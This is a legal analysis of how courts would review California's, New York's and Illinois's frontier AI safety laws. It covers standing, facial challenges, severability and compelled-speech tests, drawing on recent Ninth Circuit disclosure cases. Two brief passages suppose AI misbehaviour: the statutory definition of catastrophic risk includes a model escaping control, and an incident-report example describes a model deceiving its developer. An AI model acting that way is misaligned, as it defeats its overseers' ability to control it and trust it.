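# Judicial Review of Frontier AI Regulation: Severability and Challenges to Individual Provisions

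## The rules at issue and the order in which a court takes the questions

Frontier AI regulation places duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, the states have taken the lead. California, New York and Illinois each require these companies, called frontier developers, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether such a law conflicts with a higher one, here usually the federal Constitution or a federal statute, and to refuse to enforce it if it does. A conflict rarely affects every part of a statute, so a court that finds one duty invalid has to decide whether the others stay in force. This is the question of severability.

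### The three state laws

The California Legislature acted first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and according to the policy group Center Forward (2026), it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that align the act with California's (law firm summary by Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The replacement text applies from 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

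Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the third state law of this kind and the first to require an annual independent audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement requirement and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements take effect on 1 January 2028.

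The three laws share most of their definitions, often word for word. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

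| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Who enforces | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use. All: publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
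| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a statement of ownership and contacts and share the cost of administration | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations. An office in the Department of Financial Services takes filings and writes rules | 1 January 2027 |
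| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | As in New York, plus an annual independent audit for large developers | Attorney General; up to $1 million, then $3 million. The state emergency management agency takes filings | 1 January 2027 for filing and whistleblower duties; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit |

Dunne (2026) says the three statutes look deliberately coordinated. So when a judge in one state interprets "catastrophic risk," courts in the other two will certainly read the ruling, though they need not follow it.

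SB 315 as engrossed (the print prepared after passage by its first chamber) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report and report incidents, although the law firm Akerman describes the bill as applying only to large frontier developers. The main civil penalties do apply only to large developers, and California and New York follow the same pattern. A smaller developer thus has duties with no matching fine, which may make it hard for that company to show that the law threatens it.

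### Reporting, evaluation and licensing duties

A reporting duty requires a company to publish information about a model or send it to a public body. Under SB 53, developers must publish a safety framework and a transparency report on their websites, with redactions where needed to protect trade secrets or security. They must send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature exempted those reports from the state's public records law. A company that must address the public has a more obvious First Amendment speech claim than one that must file a confidential report.

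An evaluation duty requires a company to assess a model's risks or let an outside auditor check its safety practice. The Illinois audit is the enacted example. Under the engrossed bill, a large developer must hire a third party with which it shares no financial interest and give it access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A challenger could attack the inspection, the auditor's findings or the duty to publish them.

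The auditor in Illinois checks whether a company complies with the statute and the company's own plan, and does not decide whether the model is safe enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would go further by having verification organisations judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment is much more contestable than whether a company followed its own plan.

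A licensing duty requires a company to get official permission before it trains, releases or continues to offer a model. None of the three state laws contains one. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework in September 2023 under which an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "license", but applies it to the verification organisations that carry out inspections. The Commerce Department would grant their licenses and could revoke them.

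New York's rule is better described as a filing duty, though it comes closest in form to a licence and a challenger may well call it one. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without having a current disclosure statement on file and having paid its share of the costs. The statement covers only identity, addresses, owners and contact persons, plus whatever else the form requires. The New York State Senate included no power to reject a complete filing or to withdraw one. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Illinois has a nearly identical rule.

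A ban on release is not always a licensing requirement. An early print of the New York bill, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and answered in court after release if the Attorney General disagreed, whereas a licence would have made them wait for an official's approval. American courts are far more suspicious of licences than of rules enforced after release when speech is involved. The amended act contains neither the ban nor the annual audit that the early print required.

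In July 2026 Congress had bills before it but had enacted no comparable statute. One of those bills, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state AI laws, which Bullock (2026) regrets in *Congress Should Do Something*. The European Union's AI Act also places duties on providers of the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, describes their broad contours as converging, although governments still disagree on key definitions and scope.

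### What a court does when it reviews a law

A constitutional challenge to a state law usually begins in one of two ways. A company, or a trade association on behalf of its members, can sue the official who would enforce the law and ask a judge to forbid enforcement. Or the company can wait until the Attorney General sues it for a penalty and then argue in its defence that the duty is invalid. Either way, the court rules only on enforcement, and the law's text stays in the statute book until the legislature repeals it.

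The level of scrutiny a court applies determines how much justification the state must offer, and in practice it often decides the case. Ordinary economic regulation gets rational-basis review, the mildest test. The law stands if a legislature could reasonably have thought that it served some legitimate purpose, and the challenger has to rule out every such purpose. Intermediate scrutiny applies to many restrictions on commercial speech and to rules that burden speech regardless of its content. The law must directly advance a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than needed. Strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, generally applies to laws that single out speech for its subject or viewpoint. The state has to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

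Compelled speech, meaning speech the law requires a person or company to make, complicates this ladder. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception. In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply that lenient standard to a California law requiring crisis pregnancy centres to tell clients about state-sponsored services that included abortion. A safety framework falls somewhere between these two cases. Akerman places the Illinois disclosures closer to the factual information in *Zauderer*, because they describe internal processes and external events.

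Some constitutional claims have their own tests. A law is void for vagueness if it fails to give fair notice of what it forbids or leaves officials free to enforce it arbitrarily. A state law can also be invalid because it discriminates against interstate commerce or burdens it too heavily, or because federal law displaces it. Before the governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman expected challengers to argue compelled speech, vagueness and interstate commerce, and thought the law was fairly defensible against all three. No court has endorsed that assessment.

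Lawsuits take years, so the first major dispute is usually over a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops enforcement while the case is decided. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required the challenger to show that it is likely to win in the end, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order serves the public interest. When the opponent is the government, the last two requirements largely merge. Federal courts also treat even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm. A developer with a good speech claim has therefore largely met the test, and the hearing becomes an early argument about the merits. A developer that objects only to the expense of an audit has more to prove, because courts do not ordinarily treat compliance costs as irreparable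 harm, though some do when the company could never recover the money from the state.

A judge who grants an injunction at this stage is predicting the outcome of the case, may have seen only affidavits, and may rule the other way after trial. The injunction can still decide what happens to the law in practice, and sometimes the lawsuit alone contributes to the outcome. Colorado repealed a law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it and the federal government joined the suit on xAI's side. Akerman adds that the state's political retreat was already well under way by then, so the suit may have changed little.

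### Four questions, in order

The court first decides whether this party may sue now. A federal court has no power to rule on a law's validity unless the plaintiff faces a real and sufficiently imminent injury from it. The answer is not obvious because the companies with the most at stake may not want to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while the open opposition came from trade groups such as the Computer and Communications Industry Association.

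The court then has to establish *what exactly the challenger attacks*. The target may be the whole act, one section or a single phrase, and the challenge may cover all its applications (a facial challenge) or only its application to the challenger (an as-applied challenge). A broader challenge can block more of the law but requires more proof. The court has to identify the target before it can ask *whether that provision passes the test that applies to it*, because SB 315 contains rules on compelled publication, confidential reporting, private inspection and employment, and no single level of scrutiny fits them all.

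If the court finds the provision invalid, the last question is what happens to the rest of the law. Severance means that the court disregards the invalid provision, or the invalid application, and leaves the rest in force. Otherwise, the court strikes down the whole law. For SB 53, that would include the whistleblower protections and even CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster that the legislature put in the same bill. A judge who temporarily blocks a law by injunction must also decide how much of it to block.

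Under SB 53, for example, a developer with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and risks up to $1 million per violation, so it probably has standing to challenge that duty. A company below the threshold has no framework duty to challenge. The developer must next choose which part to challenge, because one sentence of the statute requires it to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and a free-speech claim fits publication far better than the rest. On the merits, the state will describe the framework as a factual account of what the company does and ask for lenient review. The developer will answer that how to manage catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion and ask for strict scrutiny. If the developer wins, the duty to write and follow an unpublished framework could still operate, but awkwardly, because SB 53 does not require developers to send their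 frameworks to the state. The Attorney General would be enforcing a document that she or he had never seen. (New York's regulator may consider requiring developers to submit theirs.) The duty to publish summaries of risk assessments made under the framework would be open to much the same free-speech objection. Incident reporting does not depend on the framework, so a court would have little reason to disturb it.

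## Who can sue, when, and whether to attack the whole law or one provision

### Standing for each provision

A federal court can hear a constitutional challenge only from a plaintiff with standing. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and judges have derived three requirements from that limit. The plaintiff must have a concrete injury or face one soon, the injury must result from the defendant's allegedly unlawful conduct, and the requested court order must be likely to relieve it. A small financial loss is enough, but the plaintiff must meet all three requirements for each provision it challenges. For example, a developer that objects to an audit must show separately how the incident-reporting duty injures it before it can challenge that duty too.

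In *California v. Texas* (2021), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to dismiss a challenge to the entire Affordable Care Act on this ground. The 2010 act required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. In 2017 Congress set the penalty at zero but left the requirement in the text. Texas, 17 other states and two individuals argued that the requirement had become unconstitutional and that the rest of the act had to be struck down with it. The Court decided neither point. The individuals had spent money on insurance, but no official could punish them for going without it, so no government action had caused the expense. The states had real costs, such as filing insurance forms for their employees, but those costs came from other sections of the act, which nobody claimed were unconstitutional.

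The states also argued that the requirement, even without a penalty, led more people to enrol in Medicaid, which the states help to fund. Only four of the 21 officials' statements they filed attributed added costs to the requirement, and all four covered years when the penalty still existed. An injury that depends on other people's choices is harder to prove. A start-up that builds products on Claude and fears that SB 53 will delay new models would have this problem, because its loss would depend on how Anthropic responded to the statute.

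A small frontier developer may also have trouble suing, since SB 53's civil penalties do not apply to it. California could argue that the developer's duty to publish transparency reports is unenforceable, like the insurance requirement after 2017. The developer would need to identify another way the state could enforce the duty. One might be California's unfair competition law, which allows suits over business practices that another statute forbids. No court has decided whether that law covers breaches of SB 53.

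These limits bind only federal courts, and state courts have their own standing rules, which are often looser. A developer that the Attorney General sues for a penalty does not need standing to defend itself.

### Suing before the state enforces the law

A company can challenge a law before breaking it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), the company must intend to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the statute arguably forbids, and it must face a credible threat of enforcement. To challenge SB 53's publication duty this way, a developer would have to explain what it would withhold or word differently if the law did not exist. That may be difficult for a company that already publishes a safety framework voluntarily and has praised laws requiring one.

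Trade associations sometimes sue before a law takes effect. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, did this in 2022 against the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's online safety law. The case has since produced two appeal rulings, the later being the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California and eight other western states, so its rulings will govern most federal challenges to SB 53.

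An association needs at least one member that could have sued on its own, and judges differ over how much it must reveal about that member. The Ninth Circuit heard argument on this in July 2026, in a case about a California law that bars employers from punishing workers who skip meetings on politics or religion. According to the National Law Review, Judge Richard Paez asked whether the business groups had identified any employer that intended to hold such a meeting and discipline absentees. Judge Richard Tallman replied in effect that courts are more generous in free-speech cases, because fear of enforcement can keep people from speaking. The court had not ruled when that report appeared. An association challenging SB 53 would be wise to file a sworn statement from a large developer describing what the developer would do without the law.

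The Supreme Court has recently been receptive to early suits. In April 2026 it unanimously let a crisis pregnancy centre challenge New Jersey's subpoena for information about its donors. *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, 2026) explains that the subpoena injured the centre as soon as the state issued it, before any court had enforced it, because it would deter donors. A developer facing a state demand for confidential safety records could cite this ruling, but it would have to show a comparable harm, and giving the state test results is unlikely to deter people from associating with an AI company.

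A claim can also be premature, or "unripe", when the facts needed to decide it do not exist yet. Courts ask whether they can resolve the issue now and how much waiting would harm the plaintiff. In its 2026 ruling, the Ninth Circuit noted that an earlier panel had found NetChoice's challenge to the age-verification rules in another California law unripe, partly because companies might be able to verify ages in the background without asking users for anything. The burden on speech would depend on the verification method, which nobody had chosen yet.

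The Illinois audit duty starts in 2028, so an early challenge to it could face the same objection. A developer that sued in 2026 because an auditor might demand its most sensitive research would be guessing about what the auditor will request. A claim that Illinois cannot compel an outside audit at all depends much less on such details, and a developer that must spend money in 2027 to prepare has a reason to sue before the duty starts. In New York, a developer would have to wait for the new office in the Department of Financial Services to write a rule before challenging it.

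### Using one provision to attack another

Lawyers have tried to get around the provision-by-provision rule with a theory usually called standing through inseverability. Suppose provision A is unconstitutional but does not affect a company, while provision B is valid but costs the company money. The company argues that A and B are inseparable, so a court that strikes down A must also strike down B, which would remove the cost. On this theory, the injury from B is enough to let the company challenge A.

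In *California v. Texas* the majority refused to consider the theory because the plaintiffs had not directly argued it in the lower courts or raised it when they asked for review. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have accepted it. He imagined a statute in which provision A imposes a duty on the plaintiff, provision B imposes a duty on somebody else, and provision C excuses the plaintiff from A if a court strikes down B. The plaintiff would gain from a ruling against B, and a court that refused to hear the case would ignore provision C.

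That example is convincing because provision C is an inseverability clause. But most statutes have no such clause, and then the plaintiff has to persuade the court that A and B are inseparable for some other reason.

Justice Alito also pointed to cases where the Court had considered such arguments. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), a law firm resisted an agency's demand for information by arguing that Congress had unlawfully protected the agency's director from dismissal. That alleged defect concerned the authority of the official making the demand, a closer connection than Texas had. *Minnesota v. Mille Lacs Band of Chippewa Indians* (1999) is stronger support for his argument. The Court held that an 1850 order could not revoke the bands' hunting rights because the revocation was inseparable from the order's unlawful provision on removing the bands from their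 land.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, thought the theory might work in some circumstances. But he noted that the Court had never examined it in detail, and that cases which merely assume standing do not settle the question. He also thought the answer depended on what severability is. If it is a remedy that a court grants after finding a violation, the theory fails, because the plaintiff needs standing before the court considers remedies. The theory can succeed only if severability is a matter of what the statute means, so that B has no legal force once A is invalid. A 2020 column on the legal website Justia called the remedial view the majority position, though perhaps a declining one.

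The Court came near the issue again six days later in *Collins v. Yellen*, a dispute over the independence of a federal housing regulator. Law professors immediately disagreed about what it had done. Josh Blackman wrote on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that the two cases had similar facts and that the theory was unobjectionable in principle. A colleague replied on the same blog, in *Collins, California, and Standing-as-Usual*, that the Court had not endorsed the theory, and the question is still open.

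The inseverability theory of standing looks weak for the current frontier AI laws. For example, a small developer that must publish transparency reports under SB 53 might want to attack the safety framework duty, which applies only to large developers. It would have to argue that its own reporting duty has no legal force without the framework duty. Yet a company can describe a new model even if no one has published a framework. The small developer would do better to attack the reporting duty directly. A plaintiff that wants to rely on inseverability should say so in its first complaint, since the Court treated Texas's failure to press the point as a reason not to hear it.

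### The whole law or one application

A plaintiff with standing next has to choose between an as-applied challenge, limited to its own circumstances, and a facial one. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), which upheld a law allowing judges to detain dangerous defendants before trial, the Supreme Court said a facial challenger must show that "no set of circumstances exists" in which the law would be valid, so one valid application defeats the claim.

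Fallon (2020), in *Facial Challenges, Saving Constructions, and Statutory Severability*, argues that courts strike down laws on their face far more often than the *Salerno* formula suggests. Under tests such as strict scrutiny, the statute itself must be narrowly tailored, and a statute that fails is usually invalid for everyone. In his example, *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Court struck down Oklahoma's ban on selling weak beer to young men, which did not apply to young women, without asking whether the ban might be valid for those young men who would drink and drive. The Court has also held a law void for vagueness even though some conduct clearly fell within it. *Salerno* is therefore less of an obstacle to facial challenges than it appears, although a state will certainly quote it against claims based on interstate commerce or federal preemption.

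Free-speech claims have their own test for facial invalidity, which the Court explained in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). A law fails if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional compared with its plainly legitimate ones. A court first determines which activities of which actors the law regulates. It then decides which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weighs them against the rest. *Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws on how social media companies moderate content. The lower courts had concentrated on products such as Facebook's main feed, and the Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had examined how the laws affected other services, such as direct messages.

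NetChoice had the same problem when it challenged California's children's law. The act covers any online business whose service children are likely to access, and it lists six indicators of likely access. NetChoice argued that this definition depends on a site's content and therefore subjects every duty in the act to strict scrutiny. The trial judge agreed and blocked the whole law. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the injunction.

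The judges accepted that some of the indicators, such as cartoons or advertisements aimed at children, may require a business to review its content. But any single indicator is enough for the act to apply, and two of them concern only how many children use the service. California suggested that the act might therefore cover ride-hailing, ticketing and payment apps, whatever they publish. NetChoice did not directly address those examples, and the trial judge had made no findings about them. The Ninth Circuit held that the challenger has to supply this evidence, though it admitted that a complete survey of a law this broad might be unrealistic. It left some individual prohibitions blocked because they were too vague, and sent a question about severability back to the trial court.

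In 2024, the same judges had taken a different approach to the act's requirement that businesses write reports assessing how their services might harm children. That requirement raised the same First Amendment problem in every application to a covered business, so NetChoice did not need to list apps to show that the requirement was probably invalid on its face.

### Applying the two steps to SB 53

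A challenge to SB 53 based on its definition of a frontier developer would probably fail. The definition's computing threshold is the same whether a model writes poetry or computer code, although a developer could point out that the legislature chose it because it worried about what powerful models might tell people. California's position would be stronger than it was in the children's case, where some indicators did refer to content. The definition also imposes no duty of its own, and the Ninth Circuit told NetChoice to direct such challenges at the provisions that do.

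A challenge to the duty to publish a safety framework has much better prospects. The first step in *Moody* is manageable because so few companies train models of this size. A developer could list them and describe what each must publish, which NetChoice could hardly do for every online business that children might use. The parties might still dispute whether the list includes a company that adapts another developer's very large open model, because later fine-tuning counts towards the threshold.

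The second step depends more on how uniform the duty is than on how many companies it covers. Every large developer must publish the same kind of document on the same subject. If California cannot force one of them to publish its views on catastrophic risk, it is hard to see why it could force another. The 2024 ruling on children's risk reports supports this reasoning, even though that duty applied to a far larger and more varied group.

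California's best reply would be to count each required item as a separate application. SB 53's transparency reports include plain facts, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, and a framework also describes matters such as cybersecurity practices. Many of these applications may be valid, which would make the facial challenge much harder. *Moody* does not settle how finely to divide a single compelled document. Incident reports vary even more. A report that thieves took a model's weights and someone was hurt describes an event, while a report that a model deceived its developer requires a judgment about whether the deception increased catastrophic risk.

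The framework duty is easier to challenge on its face because it applies to a small, uniform group of companies, but this does little to help a challenge to SB 53 as a whole. The uniformity also helps the state, because if the duty is valid for one large developer, it is probably valid for all of them. A failed challenge may also complicate later suits.

### Whom an injunction protects

Until recently, a single federal judge could block a policy for everyone in the country. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about President Trump's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably have no power to do this. An injunction may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should go no further than that requires. The ruling rests on the powers Congress gave federal courts in 1789, so it should also apply to an injunction against a state attorney general. State courts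 can follow their own rules. The Court left open whether judges may still set aside a federal agency's rule for everyone, which would matter if Congress created a licensing agency for AI.

If Google alone won an injunction against SB 53's publication duty, California could still enforce the duty against xAI, even if the judge had found it invalid on its face. xAI would have to bring its own case. The trial judge's decision would not bind any other judge, but a published Ninth Circuit opinion endorsing it would bind every federal trial judge in California, and xAI's case would then be easy.

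An association can win protection for its members, though it is less settled how far this protection extends to members it has not identified. *CASA* also left class actions available, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. But a class must have too many members for each to join the suit individually, and courts often look for about forty. There may be fewer than forty frontier developers, though they can sue together if they are willing.

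All this makes an as-applied challenge more attractive than it used to be. It requires evidence about only one company, and winning gives that company much the same protection as a facial win would. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for a Colorado counsellor who had challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy only as it applied to her. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that strict scrutiny applies to the ban when the therapy consists of talk, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). Both lower courts had accepted her standing to sue before enforcement, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chiles v. Salazar*. A developer can plead both kinds of challenge, but it has to argue both properly. NetChoice gave its as-applied claims a single sentence in its request for an injunction against the children's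 law, and the trial judge rejected them for that reason.

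## Reporting and publication duties under the First Amendment

A developer that challenges the duty to publish a safety framework will first argue about which First Amendment test applies, because the choice of test often decides the case. The closest guidance for SB 53 comes from two Ninth Circuit cases on other California laws, one about greenhouse gas emissions and the other about AI training data.

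### How a court chooses the test

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, in which the Supreme Court held that Ohio could discipline a lawyer for an omission in a newspaper advertisement. Philip Zauderer had offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and told them they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but not that they might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that a business has very little constitutional interest in withholding a plain fact about its own terms, so a state may require the business to disclose it unless the burden is undue. Several appeals courts have since applied the test to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception, such as protecting health. In 2019, for example, the Ninth Circuit let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal limits on radio-frequency exposure.

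In *NIFLA v. Becerra*, the Supreme Court gave two reasons for not applying this test to licensed pregnancy centres. Their notice described services that the state offered, not their own, and abortion was a controversial subject. The Court also held invalid a requirement that unlicensed centres state in their advertising that they had no medical licence, even though this was a plain fact about the speaker. California had shown only a hypothetical problem, and some centres would have had to print the notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. California will cite that sentence in defence of SB 53.

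Judges disagree about what makes a disclosure controversial. In the Ninth Circuit, *Zauderer* can cover a plain fact about a divisive subject but not a disputed scientific claim. In *NAWG v. Rob Bonta* (2023), farm groups challenged a cancer warning that California required for glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. One international agency had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, while the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and California lost because it could have spread its message in less burdensome ways than requiring companies to do it. Researchers disagree at least as much about whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe.

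When *Zauderer* does not apply, the state must pass intermediate scrutiny if the speech is commercial and usually strict scrutiny otherwise. The narrowest definition of commercial speech covers only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. Courts also use a looser definition that considers whether the speech refers to a product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A safety framework is not an advertisement, so California needs the looser definition to get intermediate scrutiny.

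California lost on this point in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A state law, AB 587, required social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderate content. According to the extract on The Volokh Conspiracy, each company had to explain whether and how its terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and give statistics on the posts it had flagged. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech. A company that says what it counts as hate speech is taking a position on a political question, in categories the state chose. The reporting rules therefore faced strict scrutiny and probably failed it. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the reporting rules, but the duty to post terms of service remained. A few weeks before the *X Corp.* ruling, the court had reasoned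 similarly about the children's impact assessments.

### Three kinds of climate report

On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit had to decide how to classify three kinds of corporate report under the First Amendment. California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions every year. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 emissions come from its suppliers, customers and other outside parties. A companion law, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report publicly every two years on how climate change threatens their finances and how they are responding. The court estimated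 that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued in 2024, arguing in part that the laws compelled companies to speak the state's preferred views on climate change. A trial judge refused to block either law in August 2025. Three months later, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 while it considered the appeal.

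California won on Scopes 1 and 2. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for two of the three judges, held that these disclosures are commercial speech because they state facts about a company's own operations and bear on investment. She compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test applied. It accepted that California had a substantial interest in informing investors and reducing emissions, and relied on studies that found emissions cuts of roughly 7 to 8 percent under similar reporting rules.

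The majority did reject California's argument that the reports would counter misleading environmental claims. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the state had not shown that companies routinely mislead anyone when they discuss climate change. California would face the same problem if it defended SB 53 as a remedy for misleading safety claims, unless it could cite actual examples from developers.

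The Scope 3 requirement failed because it covers emissions from independent suppliers and customers. The majority held that their conduct is too loosely connected to a company's own operations and its dealings with investors for the disclosures to count as commercial speech. Under strict scrutiny, the state then had to show that it needed the disclosures. A company would have to collect the figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify the burden. California could instead encourage voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates, and it had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions. The challengers had also proposed state estimates as an alternative to Scope 1 and 2 reports, but the court rejected that argument, largely because a lower level of scrutiny applied.

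SB 261 failed for a reason closer to the one in *X Corp.* As Morrison Foerster describes the ruling, a company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, then judge how climate change should affect its strategy. The majority saw this as a demand for subjective opinions on a politically contested subject, writing that SB 261 "requires companies to answer a speculative and contested policy question" (quoted by WilmerHale). The court also suggested less restrictive ways to reduce emissions, including regulating them directly. A state law that requires a company to reduce a risk may therefore be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that requires the company to discuss it.

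Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the *X Corp.* opinion, dissented in part and would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that emissions figures do not become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. That objection is stronger against AI safety reports, which legislators wanted mainly to protect the public.

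In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit only predicted who will win, since the trial has not taken place. It also sent back the question of whether the Scope 3 duty is severable from the rest of SB 253. If the trial judge decides it is not, California could lose even the emissions reports that the Ninth Circuit allowed. Petitions for rehearing were due by 23 November unless the court granted an extension. The Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no petitions on 18 November. WilmerHale expected further review because the judges had divided.

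### The training-data case

Nine days after *Sanchez*, a Ninth Circuit panel heard an AI developer's challenge to another California disclosure law, AB 2013. The law requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used in development. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that the summary must address twelve topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the company collected it. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022, including those no longer in regular use.

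xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on 29 December 2025. It claimed that AB 2013 compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win on any of these claims. Some commentators described this as a decision to uphold the law. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out that the judge had found only that xAI did not meet the standard for early relief.

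xAI's brief on appeal called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In the trial court the company had argued that consumers do not care about training data. This matters to the choice of test, because a disclosure that no customer would use is harder to connect to a transaction. California answered that the summaries give people facts with which to compare AI models and are therefore "classic commercial speech", a phrase that MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes from its July brief.

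Several outside groups filed briefs for California. One, *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech is not limited to speech that proposes a transaction. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues more broadly that a few large companies control what anyone can learn about how these systems work, and that disclosure laws let people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The reference to citizens is risky for California because the more a disclosure serves public debate, the less it resembles a product label. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, stay closer to commercial speech by comparing the summary to a list of ingredients.

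The Ninth Circuit judges seemed doubtful of xAI's case at the hearing on 18 November. They cited the court's recent decisions on climate reports and drug prices, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The drug-price decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), reversed a judgment for drug makers that had challenged an Oregon law requiring manufacturers to report large price increases and the factors behind them. So a state can apparently ask a company to explain its decisions as well as list figures. The court had not published a decision in xAI's appeal by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

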